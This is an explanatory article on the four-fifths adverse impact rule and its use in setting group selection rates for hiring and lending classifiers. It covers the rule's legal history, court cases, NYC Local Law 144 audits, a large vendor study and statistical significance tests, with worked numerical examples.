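# Using the Four-Fifths Rule to Set Group Selection Rates in Hiring and Lending AI

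## The rule and the number a rate-setting classifier needs

Employers and lenders use classifiers, statistical models that learn from past records, to decide which applicants get an offer or a loan. Most classifiers are trained without a target for the share of women or of Black applicants they accept. Others let the designer enter a share for each demographic group, and training pushes the model towards it. Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2018) built a classifier of this sort in *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, partly because an acceptance rate is a setting that the general public can understand. Somebody still has to choose the rates. A designer can count how often each group received the favourable label in the training records, but Kehrenberg and colleagues write that the rate an unbiased process would have produced "cannot be estimated from the data", so it has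 to come from another source.

The four-fifths rule is a guideline from the 1970s that American federal agencies use to assess hiring. They compare the rate at which an employer selects each group with the rate for the group selected most often, and they generally treat anything below 80 percent of that highest rate as evidence of a problem. Fairness software can lead designers to assume that meeting the 80 percent threshold is enough. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) examined seven toolkits for measuring bias in models and found that six suggested this threshold. Audit-AI's documentation described four-fifths as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

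The four-fifths rule is not a legal rule "and has never been", as Raghavan and Kim (2026) write in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. The agencies wrote it to direct their own investigators, and their wording is more hedged than the software suggests.

### Terms and a running example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 openings at an employer. Six hundred applicants belong to group A and 400 to group B. Without adjusting for group, the employer's model selects 150 from A and 50 from B.

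| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Selected | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Selection rate | 25% | 12.5% | 20% |

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who get the favourable decision, here an offer. Group A has the highest rate, so it is the *reference group*. The *adverse impact ratio* is another group's selection rate divided by the reference group's. For group B, it is 12.5 / 25 = 0.50, well below 0.8.

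Two other rates are easy to confuse with the selection rate. The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the favourable label in the training data, so it reflects past decisions or outcomes, including any bias in them. The *target rate* is the selection rate that the designer instructs the classifier to produce. The classifier can miss this target, and the designer need not set it equal to the base rate. The four-fifths rule applies only to the ratio between the groups' selection rates, but the classifier needs a separate target rate for A and for B.

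In law, *disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* is the theory that a practice applying the same test to everyone can still be unlawful if it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. The four-fifths rule developed around disparate impact, but a designer who sets different rates for different groups also has to consider disparate treatment, because those rates depend on group membership.

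### The text of the rule

The four-fifths rule is the first sentence of section 1607.4(D) of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 2024). The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice adopted the guidelines in 1978. Under the rule, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the top group's rate, and generally do not if it is above 80 percent. The rule doesn't cover a ratio of exactly 0.8, which is awkward for anyone who plans to aim at that figure.

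The benchmark is the group with the highest selection rate, which need not be the largest group, white applicants, or men. Watkins and colleagues point out that the best-known formula in the fairness literature, called "disparate impact", puts the majority group's rate in the denominator. The two calculations agree only when the majority group has the highest rate. If a smaller group does, the formula can give a ratio that looks acceptable when the ratio under the Guidelines is low.

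The word "generally" appears in both halves of the sentence, and the rest of the paragraph gives the exceptions. A gap smaller than the threshold may still amount to adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions have discouraged applicants disproportionately on grounds of race, sex or ethnic group. A larger gap may not amount to adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates different from the usual pool from that group.

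Both exceptions about applicants exist because selection rates have applicants in the denominator, and an employer has some influence over who applies. EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978), which published the Guidelines, explains that an employer who recruits widely may draw an unusually large pool, so the ratio alone would unfairly expose it to enforcement. An employer with a bad reputation may deter people who think applying is futile. If the few who do apply succeed at a respectable rate, the employer would escape scrutiny under the ratio because of its own discrimination.

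The paragraph also covers missing and thin evidence. Where the figures suggest adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results over a longer period, or results from the same procedure used in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere. If an employer has not kept the records that the Guidelines call for, the agencies may infer adverse impact from that failure, provided that the employer has too few members of the group in the job category compared with the relevant labour market. (For jobs filled from within, the comparison is with the employer's own workforce.)

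All of this helps an agency decide when to look further. The 1978 preamble describes the rule as "not a legal definition of discrimination" but a practical device for keeping the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies. The agencies repeated the point in EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers to Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). Raghavan and Kim note that the Guidelines also explicitly exclude individual complaints of discrimination from their scope.

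Still, employers had a strong reason from the start to stay above the four-fifths line. An employer whose selection procedure showed no adverse impact did not have to validate it with a study linking it to job performance, and such studies were technically complex and costly. By 1978 some employers were already treating the line as a hiring target. The preamble describes employers who kept a written test that screened out minority applicants, then made up for it by hiring enough of the minority applicants who passed to satisfy the four-fifths figure. A classifier with target rates automates a practice that the agencies knew about when they adopted the rule.

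### From *Griggs* to the Guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but allowed employers to use professionally developed ability tests, so long as they did not design, intend or use them to discriminate. Some employers read this as permission to use any professionally developed test, whatever its effect on minority applicants, if they did not intend to discriminate. The EEOC rejected this reading in its 1966 guidelines, and the Department of Labor did the same for federal contractors in 1968. Both agencies held that intent was irrelevant and that an employer had to justify a test that screened out a higher proportion of minority applicants than of others.

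The Supreme Court settled the dispute in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a utility in North Carolina, had required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs, and these requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white workers. The Court held that Title VII covers practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", a phrase that SIOP's *The Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures* quotes. An employer's good intentions did not make a requirement lawful if it worked against a minority group and was unrelated to the ability to do the job. Congress confirmed this interpretation when it amended Title VII in 1972.

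*Griggs* concerned requirements that disqualified Black applicants at a "substantially higher rate", but the Court did not say how much higher the rate had to be, so lower courts had to decide for themselves. In *Chance v. Board of Examiners* (1972), the Second Circuit found a disparity of about 1.5 to 1 sufficient. Three years later, in *Taylor v. Safeway Stores*, the Tenth Circuit found a disparity of more than 2 to 1 (4.27 percent against 2.01 percent) insufficient. Employers therefore had little guidance on which of their tests to validate.

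California used the 80 percent figure before the federal agencies did. In 1971 the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission appointed a Technical Advisory Committee on Testing, and in October 1972 it published the committee's guidelines. Watkins and Chen (2024), in a later version of *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the earliest mention of the figure to this document. The guidelines required the difference between the groups' rejection rates to be statistically significant at the 0.05 level, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty if the groups really fared alike. They also said that there was no adverse effect, by definition, if the protected group's acceptance rate was at least 80 percent of the rate for everyone else. The figure therefore began as a safe harbour for employers, since a ratio below it did not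 establish an adverse effect unless the difference in rejection rates was also significant. The federal agencies later weakened the safe harbour by adding the word "generally", and they made a ratio below 80 percent evidence in its own right.

Watkins and Chen searched for an official written justification for the committee's choice of 80 percent and found none. They did find an account in Dan Biddle's 2006 handbook for practitioners, which attributes the test to two compromises. Some of those who worked on the guidelines wanted a statistical test as the main step, but the commission's field consultants could not realistically carry one out. The committee was also split between 70 percent and 90 percent, so it settled in the middle. This account is a recollection printed more than thirty years after the event and deserves some caution, but no rival account has surfaced. Nothing in it ties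 80 percent to a measurement of harm, to labour-market data or to a view of what share of jobs any group ought to get, which is a serious weakness for someone looking for target rates.

The Office of Federal Contract Compliance, which policed discrimination by government contractors, soon adopted the 80 percent figure, using it in a 1974 memorandum as a trigger for closer review. But by the end of 1976 the EEOC and the other agencies had produced two different sets of guidelines on selection. The Carter administration pressed for a single position, more than 200 organisations and individuals commented on a draft, and the Uniform Guidelines appeared on 25 August 1978. The EEOC badly needed a way to sort cases. Watkins and Chen cite an interview from that year with its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, when estimates put its load at up to 80,000 investigations a year. The ratio was attractive because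 an investigator could work it out by hand. Its weight in federal enforcement is now uncertain because an executive order of April 2025 told agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact cases, though it did not change Title VII or the court decisions.

### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Raghavan and Kim describe three steps in a disparate impact claim under Title VII. The plaintiff first shows, usually with statistical evidence, that a particular employment practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. This showing, called the prima facie case, establishes only that the practice needs an explanation. The employer may then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that would meet the employer's business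 needs with less effect on the group.

The EEOC Guidelines similarly treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or satisfied certain other provisions. If two procedures serve the employer's legitimate interest and are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. A validity study should include a search for such alternatives.

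The adverse impact ratio is relevant only to the initial showing of disparity, and even there courts tend to rely on tests of statistical significance. In the running example, a ratio of 0.50 would very likely mean the employer had to defend the model, but it would not make the model unlawful. If the employer could show that the model's scores predict job performance, and nobody could identify a workable alternative with a smaller gap, selecting 150 people from A and 50 from B could be lawful.

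Suppose the plaintiff finds another model that predicts performance equally well at no extra cost and selects 140 people from A and 60 from B. The rates become 23.3 and 15 percent, and the ratio rises to 0.64. At this stage, the alternative only has to serve the employer's purpose as well as the existing model does, with a smaller gap, so it qualifies even though its ratio is still below four-fifths. An employer that refused to adopt it could lose the case.

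## Calculating the ratio: which applicants, which groups, which decision

In the running example, 150 of 600 applicants from group A got offers, compared with 50 of 400 from group B, so group B's ratio is 0.50. Those counts depend on whom the employer treats as an applicant, how it divides people into groups, and which decision it counts as selection. The text of the four-fifths rule leaves much of this open, and a different choice can move the ratio across the 0.8 threshold.

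### The pool of applicants

The simplest pool is everyone who applied, but "applied" has to be defined. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which contains the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's detailed rules for the law, defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position by submitting the necessary information in the required format. People who abandon a long online application therefore don't count, and if one group does so more often than another, the ratio won't show it.

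An employer might also leave out applicants who lack a minimum qualification. Suppose the job in the running example requires a driving licence, which 500 applicants from A and 250 from B hold, including everyone who got an offer. Among licence holders the selection rates are 30 and 20 percent, so the ratio rises to 0.67 although no offers have changed. Leaving out applicants without a licence is reasonable if the job really involves driving, but it would be a mistake if the requirement were itself in dispute. In *Griggs*, a ratio calculated only among workers with diplomas would not have shown the effect of Duke Power's diploma requirement.

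Another approach compares the people hired with the local workforce rather than with the applicants. Watkins and Chen give the example of firefighters who serve Brooklyn, who could be compared with the borough or with the whole city from which the applicants come. Suppose members of B make up 28 percent of a city's workforce and half of one borough's, and the employer's 200 offers go to 150 people from A and 50 from B as before. B's ratio is then 0.86 when measured against the city (50/280 divided by 150/720, per 1,000 workers) and 0.33 when measured against the borough.

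Courts have no fixed rule for which population to use when calculating the ratio. Watkins and Chen note that some plaintiffs lost because they chose too broad a population, while other courts accepted figures for the general population. A designer setting target rates has less freedom, because a classifier can select only from the people who apply.

### The groups

The rule refers to any race, sex or ethnic group, so an employer calculates one set of ratios for men and women and another for racial and ethnic groups. Watkins and Chen object to formulas that allow only two groups, because merging several groups into one can hide a low rate for one of them. The city's rules include a made-up audit of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". About 42 percent of Asian applicants score above the median, against 64 percent of Hispanic applicants, the highest-scoring group, so the Asian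 ratio is 0.65. If the auditor merged everyone except white applicants into one group, that group's rate would be 54 percent, higher than the white rate of 37.5 percent. The merged group would become the reference group, and the audit would no longer show the low Asian rate.

A selection process can also pass the four-fifths rule for race and for sex but fail it for a combination of the two. Suppose 200 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and the employer selects 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. The selection rate is 25 percent for Black applicants and 27.5 percent for white applicants, a ratio of 0.91. The rates for women and men are also 25 and 27.5 percent, so the ratio is the same. But the rate for Black women is 20 percent, against 30 percent for both white women and Black men, a ratio of 0.67. An employer that checked race and sex separately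 would miss this, because Black men raise the average for Black applicants and white women raise the average for women.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In another of the city's made-up audits, women have a ratio of 0.98 and no racial or ethnic group falls below 0.84, but Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.789. Only 17 of them applied, and the tool selected seven. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90.

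The city lets an auditor leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as the published summary gives the reason and the group's numbers. Those 17 women are under 1 percent of the 2,571 people in the audit, so the auditor could leave them out. In the "culture fit" audit, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4 percent of the applicants, so the auditor has to include them. Three of the four score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75 percent. If the fourth had also scored above the median, their rate would have been 100 percent, and the ratio of nearly every other group would have fallen by about a quarter. A percentage threshold is therefore a poor way to prevent unstable ratios, because a group can be above the threshold and still have very few people in it.

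The city takes its categories from the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers give the EEOC their workforce demographics. A proposed rule from the EEOC (2026) would end that report. DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with the Uniform Guidelines, parts of which the EEOC also plans to rescind. The National Law Review reported a projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule. If the report ends, the arithmetic would stay the same, but the city's rule would refer to a report that employers no longer file.

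### One step or the final result

Most hiring takes several steps, such as a test, a screening model and an interview. An employer can calculate a ratio for each step or a single ratio for the final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state of Connecticut argued that only the final result should count.

In December 1978 the state's Department of Income Maintenance gave a written examination to 329 employees, the first step towards promotion to welfare eligibility supervisor. Candidates who failed could go no further. The state later promoted 46 of those who passed, taking into account their examination scores, their job evaluations and the recommendations of their superiors. The transcript of the oral argument, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut et al., Petitioners, v. Winnie Teal et al* (1982), gives the counts from which these rates follow:

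| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the examination | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Won promotion, among all who sat the examination | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The ratio for the examination was well below four-fifths, but by the end of the process Black candidates had the higher selection rate. Under the rule, they would be the reference group, and white candidates would have a ratio of 0.59. Four Black employees who had failed the examination sued, arguing that it had a disparate impact and was unrelated to the job.

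The state's lawyer told the Court that Congress had wanted to open skilled jobs to Black workers, so the final employment decisions were what mattered. One justice suggested that the two sides differed over whether Title VII protects the group or the individual. Another asked about a test with a passing score of 75 for Black candidates and 65 for white candidates. The lawyer conceded that a good final result would not excuse such a test, because the discrimination would be intentional.

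The state lost five to four, with Justice William Brennan writing for the majority (Ballotpedia, *CONNECTICUT et al. v. TEAL et al. (1982)*). The Court held that a favourable "bottom line" is no defence when one component of the process has an unlawful disparate impact (LSD.Law, *CONNECTICUT v. TEAL Law School Study Guide*). The state therefore could not use its promotion of eleven other Black employees as a defence against the claims of the four who had failed. The Court did not decide whether the examination was unlawful, and the state could still try to show that it was job-related.

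*Teal* weakened the strategy the agencies had described in 1978 of offsetting a test's adverse impact through later hiring. The Guidelines had encouraged this to some extent, because they said agencies would usually leave the separate steps alone if the whole process showed no adverse impact. A designer who sets generous target rates in a late-stage model to offset an earlier test would face the same difficulty, because people who had failed the test could still challenge that test even if the final ratio were excellent.

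The final result still matters, because small gaps at each step accumulate. A group's overall selection rate is the product of its rates at each step, where each rate counts only the people who reached that step, so the ratios between two groups also multiply. Three steps with a ratio of 0.9 each give an overall ratio of 0.73, and three steps at exactly 0.8 give 0.51. To finish at 0.8 after three equal steps, each step needs a ratio of about 0.93. In the driving-licence example, the licence requirement has a ratio of 0.75 and the model has a ratio of 0.67 among licence holders, which multiply to give the original 0.50.

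The ratio also depends on whether it compares acceptances or rejections. Watkins and Chen point out that the same formula generally gives a different value for each. If an early screen passes 98 percent of group A and 90 percent of group B, the adverse impact ratio is 0.92, comfortably above the 0.8 threshold, yet the screen rejects people from B at five times the rate. The ratio is particularly likely to miss such a gap when a first step passes almost everyone, because it is then bound to be close to 1.

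### Models that produce a score

Many models give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide what to do with it. A selection rate then requires a cut-off, and the ratio can change a great deal with the cut-off. Suppose the model in the running example ranks all 1,000 applicants as follows:

| People above the cut-off | From A (of 600) | From B (of 400) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 80 (13.3%) | 20 (5.0%) | 0.38 |
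| Top 200 | 150 (25.0%) | 50 (12.5%) | 0.50 |
| Top 500 | 325 (54.2%) | 175 (43.8%) | 0.81 |
| Top 700 | 435 (72.5%) | 265 (66.3%) | 0.91 |

The adverse impact ratio for a set of scores can be calculated only after somebody decides how to use them. If the employer makes offers to the top 200 applicants, the ratio is 0.50. If it uses the same scores only to reject the bottom 300, the ratio is 0.91.

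Local Law 144 avoids this problem for tools that score people by fixing the cut-off at the median score of the whole sample. The auditor calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who score above the median, and divides it by the highest group's scoring rate to get the impact ratio. Auditors can therefore assess a tool even if its users choose different cut-offs or haven't chosen one. But the median may be far from the cut-off an employer actually uses. In the table, the median falls just below the top 500, so the employer would publish an impact ratio of 0.81 even though the ratio for its offers is 0.50.

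Local Law 144 sets no passing score for either kind of impact ratio. An employer must publish the ratios on its website, along with the number of applicants and the rate for each group, and must notify candidates that it uses the tool. DCWP explains in its FAQ that the law does not require any specific action based on the results. The law firm Mintz (2023) adds that employers must still determine what other anti-discrimination laws require of them, and advises caution before publishing an audit. An employer with a ratio of 0.50 could therefore comply fully with Local Law 144 while publishing a figure that a future plaintiff could use as initial evidence.

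### Pooling jobs and employers

A vendor that screens applicants for many employers can calculate a ratio for each job or pool everything into one. In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, researchers ask readers to imagine a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely recommends them for finance jobs. Averaged together, the two patterns cancel out. Pooling can hide a gap even when no job favours the group, as in this invented case:

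| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 400 of 500 (80%) | 504 of 900 (56%) | 0.70 |
| Finance job | 100 of 500 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 518 of 1,000 (51.8%) | 1.00 |

Group B has a lower selection rate than group A in both jobs, but a slightly higher rate in the pool because nine in ten of its applicants applied for the job that is easier to get. Pooling can also create a gap. Suppose both groups had selection rates of 80 percent for the warehouse job and 20 percent for the other. If nine in ten of A's applicants applied for the warehouse job while B's were evenly divided, the pooled rates would be 74 percent for A and 50 percent for B, a ratio of 0.68.

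*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Stanford article, tests how much pooling matters in real hiring. It uses records from the vendor pymetrics covering about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. The paper counts a recommendation as selection because employers typically rejected applicants pymetrics did not recommend.

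A position counted as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for the number of positions tested. White applicants had the highest pooled rate of the four largest groups, 58.3 percent.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled recommendation rate | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
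| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |

The pooled ratios agree with earlier work by pymetrics researchers, who had found no gap that would attract scrutiny. The separate ratios tell employers something quite different. If the positions with adverse impact had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the top group's rate, about 11,500 more Black applications and 29,300 more Asian applications would have gone forward. (The Stanford article reports the 26 percent figure as a share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of their applications.)

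Even grouping similar jobs hid most of the adverse impact. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but one in six of the positions tested had adverse impact against them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group to fall below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it, so a designer can't assume that a ratio achieved in training will hold for later applicants.

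About 60 percent of applicants in the study did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that their totals are too low as a result. That is likely true of the number of people affected, but the missing answers could raise or lower the ratio for any particular position. The applicants came from many countries, with London the most common city, so American law presumably did not cover some of the positions. The researchers had no independent measure of whether the models predicted job performance, and could not determine whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. They found adverse impact, which is the first step of a legal claim, but did not show that any employer broke the law.

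Their case for separate ratios is still strong, because American employment standards already assess adverse impact job by job. Local Law 144, by contrast, lets an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The city's example merges the data into a single set of ratios, and Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* reports that the data need not come from the same type of position. A pooled audit that finds no adverse impact may not help an employer much if a rejected applicant sues over one job. Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead researchers, told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". However, the judge in a case against the software company Workday has ruled that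 a vendor can also count as an employer.

Calculating a separate ratio for each job requires enough applicants for that job. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and they could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for a gap affecting Black applicants.

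## Testing the gap: what courts ask for beyond four-fifths

The adverse impact ratio measures how far apart two selection rates are but does not account for the number of applicants. Chance could easily produce a ratio of 0.64 among 50 applicants but would almost never produce it among 50,000. Most courts therefore ask plaintiffs for a test of statistical significance, which often leads to a different conclusion than the four-fifths rule, and treat the rule as one piece of evidence among others.

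### Two or three standard deviations

The Supreme Court chose its statistical test in 1977, a year before the agencies published the Uniform Guidelines, in *Castaneda v. Partida*, a case about the selection of grand juries in a Texas county. The Court wrote in a footnote that if the number of people chosen from a group differs from the expected number by more than "two or three standard deviations", a social scientist would doubt that the selection was random. It used the same test a few months later in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a case about the hiring of Black teachers.

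A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between the expected number and the number that chance produces. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so 60 heads is two standard deviations above the expected number. Chance produces a gap of at least two standard deviations about one time in twenty and at least three about one time in 370, so a threshold of "two or three" covers a wide range. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the Boston area, pointed out in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) that every number greater than two or three is simply greater than two. Most federal courts have settled on 1.96 standard deviations, which corresponds to a *p-value* of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both groups really had the same chance of selection.

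Judges sometimes misread p-values. In *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp* (2010), the Third Circuit explained a p-value of 0.05 as meaning "there is only a five percent chance that the disparity is random". But a p-value is calculated by assuming that chance alone was at work, so it can't also be the probability that this assumption is true. An employer that hired by lottery would get a p-value below 0.05 up to one time in twenty, even though all of its disparities would be random.

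The Supreme Court commented on the four-fifths rule in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), in which a Black employee sued a bank that had passed her over for promotion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in a footnote that critics had attacked the 80 percent standard on technical grounds, and that it had given courts no more than "a rule of thumb". She offered no other number. Plaintiffs had to show a disparity "sufficiently substantial" to suggest that the employer's practice had caused it, and lower courts had to decide what that meant. Raghavan and Kim conclude from the later cases that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

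### The z test and Fisher's exact test

The usual way to count standard deviations between two selection rates is the two-proportion z test:

z = (a − b) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n) ]

Here *a* and *b* are the two groups' selection rates, *m* and *n* are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the overall selection rate. The top of the fraction is the gap between the two rates, and the bottom is the standard deviation that gap would have if group membership made no difference.

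In the running example, the gap between 25 and 12.5 percent is 12.5 percentage points. Its standard deviation is about 2.6 points, so z is 4.8. The table compares this with three other results.

| Applicants from A and B | Selected from A and B | Ratio for B | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | 150 and 50 | 0.50 | 4.8 |
| 600 and 400 | 130 and 70 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 1,300 and 700 | 0.81 | 5.1 |
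| 30 and 20 | 7 and 3 | 0.64 | 0.7 |

If the employer selects 130 people from A and 70 from B, it passes both tests, since the ratio is just above 0.8 and z is below 1.96. An employer with ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates has the same ratio, but its z is 5.1, and a plaintiff could easily show that the gap was not due to chance. At fixed selection rates, z grows with the square root of the number of applicants. A vendor that kept every client's ratio at 0.81 would therefore protect its small clients much better than its large ones.

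The last row has the opposite problem. The ratio of 0.64 is well below four-fifths, but if the employer had selected one fewer person from A and one more from B, both groups would have had a selection rate of 20 percent and the ratio would have been 1.0. In their 1979 questions and answers, the agencies approve of changing the results hypothetically in this way to see whether a disparity is too small to matter.

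With numbers this low, the z test is unreliable because it uses an approximation that works best in large groups. *Fisher's exact test* avoids the approximation by counting every possible outcome. If the employer drew ten of the 50 names at random, Group B would get three or fewer places in 36 percent of draws. The usual two-sided version of the test also counts results in the other direction that are no more likely than the observed one, which raises the p-value to 0.72. Random draws would also often fail the four-fifths rule. Only six places for A and four for B would keep both groups above 0.8, so a random draw would put one group or the other below that line 72 percent of the time.

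A gap that fails the four-fifths rule may not be statistically significant even with a few hundred applicants. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with ten of each. The gap means more at the larger firm, as they say, but even there z is only 1.6, below the two or three standard deviations courts often look for.

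### False alarms and misses

Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, used simulations to estimate how often the rule produces false alarms. They gave minority and majority applicants identical score distributions, simulated a two-step hiring process, and checked whether the minority group's ratio still fell below 0.8. With 200 applicants, 12 percent of them from the minority, and a selection rate of 10 or 30 percent, the ratio fell below 0.8 in 10 to 35 percent of cases.

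A one-step lottery shows why the figure is so high. Suppose 24 of 200 applicants belong to the minority and the employer draws 20 names at random. The minority gets 2.4 places on average. With two places its ratio is 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold, but with one it drops to 0.39. About 27 percent of draws fail the rule because the minority gets one place or none. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* gives a model for calculating the exact probabilities of false alarms and of missing real gaps.

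Roth and colleagues then required a gap to be statistically significant as well as below four-fifths, which removed many of the false alarms. But a significance test also misses more of the real gaps. If an employer's process gives men a 30 percent chance of selection and women a 21 percent chance, the true ratio is 0.70. With 100 applicants of each sex, the observed ratio will still be 0.8 or higher about 30 percent of the time by chance, so the four-fifths rule will miss the gap that often. The z test will miss it about 70 percent of the time. An employer with few applicants is more likely to fail the four-fifths rule than the significance test, and the reverse is true with very many applicants.

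In a second set of simulations, Roth and colleagues used the average score differences between groups that earlier hiring research had found. An employer that used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview could expect to fail the four-fifths rule about 75 percent of the time. These failures reflected real differences in the groups' scores, so they weren't statistical false alarms. But a low ratio can't show whether the scores predicted job performance, and the employer would have to prove that they did at the second step of a case.

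Courts have mostly agreed that a low ratio is weak evidence of adverse impact when the sample is small. In *Fudge v. City of Providence Fire Department* (1985), the First Circuit refused to let a plaintiff rely on the four-fifths rule because the sample was too small. Califano and Kappelman (2012), two employment lawyers, describe a similar ruling on New York City's firefighter examination. The projected success rate of Native American candidates was below 80 percent of the white rate in two of the four years the city planned to use the results. The judge found no adverse impact because the gap in those years was less than two standard deviations.

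### When the ratio passes and the test does not

Employers have had less success with the opposite argument, that a ratio above 0.8 should excuse a statistically significant gap. In four appeals the ratio was above 0.8, but only one court accepted this argument, and only for one part of the case. The table gives the z stated in each case and the counts where the courts reported them.

| Decision | Black candidates, or women in *Stagi* | White candidates, or men in *Stagi* | Ratio | z | Enough for the first step? |
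|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Waisome*: passing a written test | 50 of 64 (78.1%) | 455 of 508 (89.6%) | 0.87 | 2.68 | No |
| *Waisome*: promotion | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 70 of 499 (14.0%) | 0.57 | 1.34 | Yes, with other evidence |
| *Isabel*: passing a written test | 47 of 63 (74.6%) | 51 of 57 (89.5%) | 0.83 | 2.35 | Yes |
| *Stagi*: eligibility for promotion | not given | not given | 0.97 | 3.86 | Possibly, so the case continued |
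| *Jones*: passing a drug test | 4,167 of 4,222 (98.7%) | 10,855 of 10,885 (99.7%) | 0.99 | 7.14 | Yes |

In the Second Circuit's *Waisome v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey* (1991), Black police officers challenged how the Port Authority promoted officers to sergeant. Candidates had to pass a written test and then an oral test. The Port Authority ranked those who remained by total score and promoted from the top of the list. The written test counted for 55 percent of that score. The Port Authority had agreed not to defend the test's validity if the court found a disparate impact, so the case depended on the size of the gap.

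The court held that the difference in pass rates on the written test was not enough, even at 2.68 standard deviations. It called a ratio above four-fifths "highly persuasive proof" that the disparity was not significant. It also accepted the trial judge's point that the gap would have lost its statistical significance if two more Black candidates had passed. That is true only if the threshold is two standard deviations, because two more passes would give a z of 1.98, still above the 1.96 that most federal courts use. The court didn't discuss failure rates, although Black candidates had failed at about twice the rate of white candidates.

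The officers still won the appeal, because passing the test was not enough to win promotion. The Port Authority went only as far as the top 85 places on the list, and nobody who scored below 76 on the written test had a realistic chance of reaching them. About 42 percent of Black candidates scored 76 or more, compared with 72 percent of white candidates, a ratio of 0.59 and a gap of 4.77 standard deviations. The gap in actual promotions was only 1.34 standard deviations, but the court attributed this to the small number of promotions and relied on the test scores to show that chance was not the explanation. An employer that uses a model's scores first to pass or fail people and then to rank them would have the same problem if it checked only the pass rates.

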